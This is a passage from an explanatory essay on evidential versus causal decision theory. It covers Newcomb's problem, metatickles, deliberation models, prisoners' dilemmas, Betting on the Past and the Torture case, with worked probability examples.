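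Neal accepts that an agent's private knowledge, including what she notices as she deliberates, is the biggest threat to such cases. In one calculation, she also knows that she has a characteristic that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share. Her confidence that the predictor is right about her falls to 56 per cent, which is still enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, with either Nozick's stakes or Shafir and Tversky's. Ahmed writes that Newcomb's problem is a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". He may turn out to be right, since Neal doubts that anyone will go to the trouble and expense of setting it up, although doing so doesn't seem to require any science fiction.

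### The metatickle

Ahmed's suggestion that Susan would learn about her desires while deciding has a more general forerunner. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own probabilities and desires always plays the same role as Susan's craving. This knowledge is called a metatickle. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the argument formally. Let C be the hidden common cause, A the act, S the state, and T a full description of the agent's probabilities and desires.

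1. C influences a rational agent's act only through her probabilities and desires, so Pr(A | T & C) = Pr(A | T & not-C).
2. If C is no evidence about the act given T, then the act is no evidence about C given T.
3. The act is evidence about S only because it is evidence about C, so Pr(S | A & T) = Pr(S | T).
4. The agent knows T, so EDT uses the same probabilities as CDT and recommends the dominant option.

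The argument applies to Newcomb's problem as well as to smoking, because the predictor must have based his forecast on something about the agent. Eells therefore thought that EDT recommends taking both boxes. Ahmed can't accept the argument in this general form, since he thinks EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger lists Ahmed among the critics of the argument's assumptions.

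Schwarz objects to the idea that Susan could break the link between smoking and the lesion by making up her mind. While she is undecided, smoking would still be bad news. Once she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but abstaining has a probability of zero. Calculating a probability given an act means dividing by the probability of the act, so the expected value of abstaining is undefined and EDT can't compare the two options.

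The worked example from the previous section supports him. Suppose Susan doesn't notice any urge, and goes from being 50 per cent to 99 per cent sure that she will smoke. Her overall probability of having the lesion rises from 50 to 79.4 per cent, but the probability is still 80 per cent if she smokes and 20 per cent if she abstains, so EDT still recommends abstaining. Becoming more confident about what she will do therefore isn't enough to change EDT's recommendation. She also has to learn about the desires behind her choice while abstaining still has some probability.

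### Models of deliberation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms tested Eells's proposal by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. Let p be the agent's probability of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and let d be the difference her choice makes to the probability of the million:

d = Pr(million | one box) − Pr(million | both boxes)

Under EDT, taking one box is then worth 1,000,000d − 1,000 dollars more than taking both, so EDT favours one box whenever d is greater than 0.001. Skyrms assumes that p falls while taking one box has the higher value and rises while taking both does. He also assumes that d shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because an agent who has nearly decided should know her own attitudes.

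For illustration, let d = 3.2p(1 − p). An agent who begins undecided, with p at 0.5, has d at 0.8. She leans towards one box, so p and d both fall. When p reaches about 0.0003, d is 0.001 and the options are equally good. If p fell any further, taking both boxes would become better and she would move back. She therefore stays at this point, almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms puts it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on both boxes only if she is nearly certain at the outset that she will take them. Since the options are tied where she stays, EDT permits her to take one box, which CDT never does.

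Eells replied that an agent may feel some urgency to decide, which would stop her from remaining in this state. Huttegger objects that an agent's impatience isn't part of her preferences about the outcomes, so including it amounts to a new decision theory. Instead of making d depend on p, he assumes that the two conditional probabilities move towards each other for as long as she deliberates, even when the options are tied. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but she keeps examining her attitudes. Once d drops below 0.001, she starts to lean towards taking both boxes, and she ends up doing so.

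This also gives an answer to Schwarz, because the link can weaken while both options still have some probability. But Huttegger assumes that deliberation weakens the link. His model can't show this, and he accepts that it sometimes won't happen. An agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could ever find out by thinking. She then believes that something besides her probabilities, her values and the decision rule she accepts influences what she does, so she doesn't expect to be "fully effective". Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent has this belief about herself.

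He doesn't think such cases should decide between the theories, since we should compare them at their best, as guides for agents who can apply them. That is reasonable if the question is which theory is correct. It does less to support Ahmed's claim about realistic cases, because real people often suspect that something they can't detect is influencing them. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Deliberation must reduce d to a tenth of a percentage point in Newcomb's problem, but only to 8 points in Shafir and Tversky's version and 25 in the central bank's. A few minutes' honest reflection could plausibly reduce d to 25 points, but it is hard to believe that it would reduce it to a tenth of a point.

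Khan shows that Huttegger's method doesn't reconcile the theories in problems where each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. In Death in Damascus, Tereza learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has probably predicted which city she will be in. Surviving is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Then

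V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9 − 10y

so staying is better when x + y is more than 0.9, and fleeing is better when it is less.

Khan supposes that x and y approach each other at the same rate, so their sum never changes. If Death is right 99 per cent of the time, x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99, so the sum is 1 and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. A causalist who takes her own leanings as evidence of where Death is doesn't settle on either city. In the version of CDT that James Joyce defends, her probability of fleeing ends up at 0.474. Huttegger's method could reproduce this figure only if x and y changed in a different way and the agent happened to stop at exactly the right point. Which city is better depends on where Death is, so this isn't a Newcomb problem and doesn't count against Ahmed. But it does show that self-knowledge doesn't always lead an evidentialist to the causalist's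 answer.

### Bermúdez's stronger claim

José Luis Bermúdez argues that an ideal agent can never face a Newcomb problem. He counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT recommend different options. As Gallow explains the argument, an agent in a realistic case can, before she decides, get all the readily available information about what the predictor expected. Her choice then tells her nothing new about the prediction, so EDT and CDT recommend the same option. Eells used similar reasoning to defend EDT.

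The argument seems to assume, without enough support, that an agent with all the available information has all the information that matters. Neal's agent could find out everything she can about herself and still not know how people like her tend to choose. Bermúdez has challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal offers his predictor as an answer.

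Ahmed doesn't need such a strong claim, because his argument concerns only realistic cases. He also couldn't endorse it, since he thinks the two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's original problem. He accepts that they also do so in some realistic prisoners' dilemmas.

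## Prisoners' dilemmas and other cases where the theories disagree

In a prisoners' dilemma, each of two people has a selfish option that is better for them whatever the other does, but if both take it, both end up worse off than if neither had. In Ahmed's version, Alice and Bob sit facing in opposite directions, each with 1,000 dollars in front of them. Each can take the money or leave it, and each gets a million dollars if and only if the other leaves theirs. Alice's winnings in dollars are:

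| | Bob leaves his 1,000 | Bob takes his 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves hers | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Alice takes hers | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with Bob's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two are the same problem. The essential features of Newcomb's problem are that the agent can't affect whether she gets the million, and that this depends on some process from which one could predict her choice. The process needn't come before the choice, and nobody has to use it to make a prediction. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. Even a poor replica will do, and the easiest one to find is another person facing the same choice.

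Let p be the probability that Bob chooses as Alice does, whichever option she takes. EDT then gives

V(leave) = 1,000,000p

V(take) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

so it recommends leaving the money if p is above 0.5005. CDT recommends taking it whatever p is, because Alice can't affect what Bob does. If Bob is more likely to match one of her choices than the other, the same threshold applies to the average of the two probabilities.

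The threshold is this low because the million is worth so much more than the thousand. Lewis's general formula for the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger. If the selfish option gains you half as much as the other person's cooperation would, p has to be above 75 per cent, and few strangers are that much alike. Lewis calls prisoners' dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", but those on which EDT and CDT disagree are probably much less common.

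Bermúdez objects that a prisoners' dilemma is not a Newcomb problem. The more certain Alice is that Bob will choose as she does, the less seriously she can take the outcomes in which they choose differently, and without those outcomes she isn't in a prisoners' dilemma. This objection has some force if Bob is her exact double. But at p = 0.6 she still thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they will choose differently, and EDT already recommends leaving the money.

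### One's own choice as evidence about other people

People seem to treat their own choices as signs of what others will do. In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most other students would make the same choice they had. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Ahmed cites it as a sign that this kind of reasoning is widespread, and he argues that, despite the effect's name, the reasoning need not be irrational.

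The psychologist Robyn Dawes had already defended it by arguing that your own choice is a sample of one, which is better than nothing. Suppose Alice has no idea what proportion of people leave the money, and considers every proportion equally likely. If she then sees one person leave it, she should be two-thirds confident that the next person will too. If she counts herself as the first person, p is two-thirds, which is far above the threshold.

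Her own choice is weaker evidence about Bob's if she has seen what other people do. On the same assumptions, after she has watched n people, her choice changes the probability that Bob leaves the money by 1/(n + 3), however those people chose. EDT recommends leaving the money as long as this change is more than a tenth of a percentage point, so she would have to watch 997 people before EDT rated the two options equally. Few people have that much information about a choice they are facing for the first time.

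The tickle defence would apply here, as it did to the laboratory predictor, if Bob resembled Alice only in his first leanings and she had noticed her own. Her final choice would then give her no further evidence about his. But Ahmed thinks she could also reasonably believe that they reason alike or carry out their decisions in similar ways. A lesion that works through Susan's desires has had its effect by the time she starts to deliberate, whereas what Bob does depends on how his own deliberation turns out.

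For example, suppose Alice leans towards taking the money, knows that Bob does too, and thinks that one in five people who start out this way change their minds. Suppose Bob's probability of changing his mind is 21 per cent if she changes hers and 19.75 per cent if she doesn't. Under EDT, leaving the money is then worth $210,000 and taking it is worth $198,500. An evidentialist could dismiss such a small remaining correlation in Susan's case because Susan had no evidence for it. Alice has some reason to expect one, since Bob is thinking about the same problem and she believes that he thinks as she does.

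Elections extend the case to millions of people. Gallow reports that Ahmed, in his introduction to the later collection, suggests that someone who votes to influence the result faces a Newcomb problem at every election. Her voting is evidence that people like her are voting too, and so that her candidate will win, but her ballot will almost certainly make no difference. If she values victory at 1,000 times the trouble of voting, EDT recommends voting if victory is more than a tenth of a percentage point more probable given that she votes than given that she doesn't. CDT recommends staying at home if her ballot has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result.

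Some people apparently do reason like this about voting. In a study that Ahmed cites, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked students to imagine that they supported one party in an election. The students were more willing to vote if told that turnout among their own party's supporters would decide the result than if told that uncommitted voters would decide it, even though a single vote has the same effect in both situations.

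Voting is a weaker example than Alice's choice. A voter already knows roughly how many people turned out at earlier elections and how enthusiastic she feels about this one, so her decision may add very little to what she knows. CDT can also recommend voting if she cares about how the result will affect millions of other people, because she might then value victory at more than ten million times the trouble of going to the polls.

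### Abrupt changes in causal advice

Since the theories really disagree about Alice, Ahmed has to argue that EDT gives her the better advice. He objects that CDT's advice changes abruptly between nearly identical cases. We can illustrate this with a machine that makes Bob's choice by copying Alice's with 99 per cent accuracy. If the machine reads the movement of her hand, she can affect what it does, and both theories value leaving the money at 990,000 dollars and taking it at 11,000. If it reads her brain a moment before she decides, she can't affect what it does. EDT's figures stay the same, but CDT now favours taking the money by 1,000 dollars, even though people who leave it still nearly always get a million.

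A causalist can answer that this small difference in timing matters a great deal. If the machine reads Alice's hand, her choice affects whether she gets the million. If it reads her brain beforehand, her choice comes too late to affect that, and taking the money is better whatever Bob chooses. Similarly, it makes sense to run for a train just before the doors close but not just after. An evidentialist can point out that the late runner no longer expects to catch the train, whereas Alice can expect the same winnings in both cases. That is true, but a causalist denies that it settles what Alice should do. Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he did.

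In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz concludes that neither answer to the prisoners' dilemma is obviously wrong. This is enough for Ahmed's defence of EDT, because the causalist was looking for a realistic case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice. But it doesn't show that EDT does better, and Ahmed relies more on the cases in his next chapter to show that.

### Betting on the Past

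Alice is now highly confident that earlier events determine everything she does, though she still thinks of her choices as free. Bob has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, which is that the way the world was in the past causes her to choose Bet 2. She must take one of two bets, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

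CDT recommends Bet 1, because she can't affect the past and Bet 1 is better by 9 dollars whether or not P is true. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2 and determinism is true, P is true and she wins a dollar. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2, which Ahmed thinks is clearly right.

Alice doesn't have to be certain of determinism. If d is her probability that the past determines her choice, and neither bet is evidence about whether it does, then under EDT Bet 2 is worth d − 10(1 − d), or 11d − 10. Bet 1 is worth −1 whatever d is. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2 if d is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Someone could well be that confident of determinism, so the case doesn't require unrealistic beliefs.

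Weirich's review of Ahmed's book gives the causalist reply. Taking Bet 1 is evidence that P is false and that Alice will lose a dollar, but if P is false, she would lose 10 dollars by taking Bet 2. Weirich compares this to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never makes mistakes, where causalists still recommend taking both boxes.

The comparison is imperfect because even a predictor with a flawless record could make a mistake without breaking a law of nature. If determinism is true and P is false, the past and the laws together rule out Bet 2, so the 10-dollar loss that Alice supposedly avoids could never have happened. A causalist can reply that even if determinism is true, we often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. But it is odd to recommend a bet for avoiding an outcome that Alice is nearly certain is impossible.

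In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that neither theory gets every case right. He accepts the causalist answer to Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's answer to Betting on the Past. He thinks an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and should assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with these facts. She should therefore use EDT on the assumption that these facts determine what she will do, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. An option's overall value is the average of the two results, weighted by how probable she thinks each assumption is.

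This explains why someone might take both boxes but also take Bet 2. But it may give causalists less than they want. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT favours taking one box by 979,000 dollars and CDT favours taking both by 1,000. If the weights are the agent's probabilities, and the predictor is equally accurate whether or not determinism is true, a probability of about 0.1 per cent for determinism is enough to favour taking one box. Kment accepts that his account differs from standard CDT on some versions of Newcomb's problem.

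Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that much of the case's force comes from how Ahmed presents it. As Bob states it, P implies that Alice will take Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. P is then within her control, and CDT also recommends Bet 2. The theories disagree only if P is solely about the remote past, for example that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with some specified set of laws, implies that she takes Bet 2. Ahmed gives a more precise version of this kind. Schwarz thinks it looks just like Newcomb's problem, with the distant past as the prediction, and leans towards the causalist answer, though not strongly. The case may therefore divide people in much the same way as Newcomb's problem does.

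Schwarz is more troubled by Betting on the Laws. In this case, Alice must affirm or deny a deterministic theory of nature that she has good reason to believe, and standard CDT permits her to deny it. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces this kind of result to the usual theory of what would have happened if we had acted differently. If the laws are deterministic, a different choice now would have required either a violation of the laws or a different past. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses a version of the case to pose a dilemma for causal theories. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by treating the laws as predictors.

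Ahmed also describes a case from quantum mechanics, in which a bet that two distant detectors will agree pays 2 and a bet that they will disagree pays 1. The detectors disagree three times in four, so EDT recommends betting on disagreement, which has an expected payoff of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for agreement. He argues that CDT permits betting on agreement.

### Paying to change a signal

Causalists have also produced new cases. In 1981 Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning it advises people to manage the news instead of improving the world. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it, because so many people find one-boxing sensible, so they offer a case called Torture instead.

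Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to release John unharmed (heads) or torture him (tails). Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes either red or green. The probability of red is 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever he sees a red light, he can pay a dollar to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

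Paying can't change how the coin landed, so CDT advises him to keep his dollar. Two hundred hypothetical repetitions of the case, with 100 heads and 100 tails, illustrate why EDT disagrees. If John never pays, he sees 180 red lights after tails and 20 after heads. If he always pays, the first light after tails is red 90 times, and each red first light makes the second light red as well. The first light is green the other 10 times, and the second is red in 9 of those. That makes 189 red lights after tails, and the same reasoning gives 29 after heads.

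| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Probability of torture given red |
|---|---|---|---|
| John pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |
| John doesn't pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |

Paying therefore lowers the probability John assigns to torture by 3.3 percentage points. He pays two dollars at most, so EDT recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about 61 dollars to him. But paying only adds red lights, which makes each one slightly weaker evidence of torture. The kidnappers torture him in half of the repetitions whether or not he pays.

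In Torture, people who pay are tortured as often as people who don't, and they also lose money. The usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, therefore counts against EDT here. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another case, a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He doubts that such comparisons prove much, because for almost any pair of theories one can find a case that favours either side. Torture also helps the critic because one can reject EDT's advice there without having to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory, for example, which asks what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output, recommends taking one box but also recommends that John keep his dollar.

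The calculation depends on a disputed view about how to reason when you don't know where you are in time. It counts red lights, so a repetition with two of them is treated as twice as likely to be the one John is in as a repetition with one. Some philosophers hold that he should learn from the light only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the probability of torture is 83.9 per cent whether or not he pays, because he sees red at least once in 99 of the tails cases and 19 of the heads cases either way. He should then keep his dollar according to EDT as well.

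Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject this restriction, but they also change the case so that it no longer matters. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John can then see a dim red light at most once, so all the major views give the probabilities of 86.7 and 90 per cent. This seems to answer the objection.

The memory loss is not essential either. In another version, John has a twin, and each is certain that they will both make the same choice. Paying is then a sign that the other twin has paid, just as Alice's leaving the money is a sign that Bob will leave his. This similarity makes it awkward for an evidentialist to use the tickle defence. If Alice can learn more about Bob from her final choice than from her inclinations, John can learn more about his twin in the same way. The two cases still differ in an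 important way, because Bob's cooperation would bring Alice a million dollars, while the twin's payment only makes a red light less informative.

In his 2021 book on evidential decision theory, Ahmed argues that a theory is like the ostrich only if it recommends manipulating beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT doesn't recommend this, but they think its advice to John is bad whether or not it counts as ostrich-like. An evidentialist could also require that an option still look best on the assumption that one has chosen it. Once John assumes that he will pay, he has already discounted the red light, so keeping the dollar looks better. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that this requirement would probably change the verdict, but object that such requirements sometimes rule out every option.

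John's situation is hardly realistic in Ahmed's sense, even with a twin in place of the memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein draw a comparison that suggests a more ordinary version. A company warns its customers the day before they get a migraine, and for an extra fee it will also send them false warnings. Suppose a customer has just had a warning, can't remember whether she has ever paid the fee, and thinks she would make the same decision today as she did before. Paying now would be evidence that she paid before and that today's warning may be false, so EDT could recommend paying. People do forget what they have signed up for, and this version doesn't need kidnappers or an identical twin. But a real customer could usually check her account first, and paying would then give her no evidence about today's warning.
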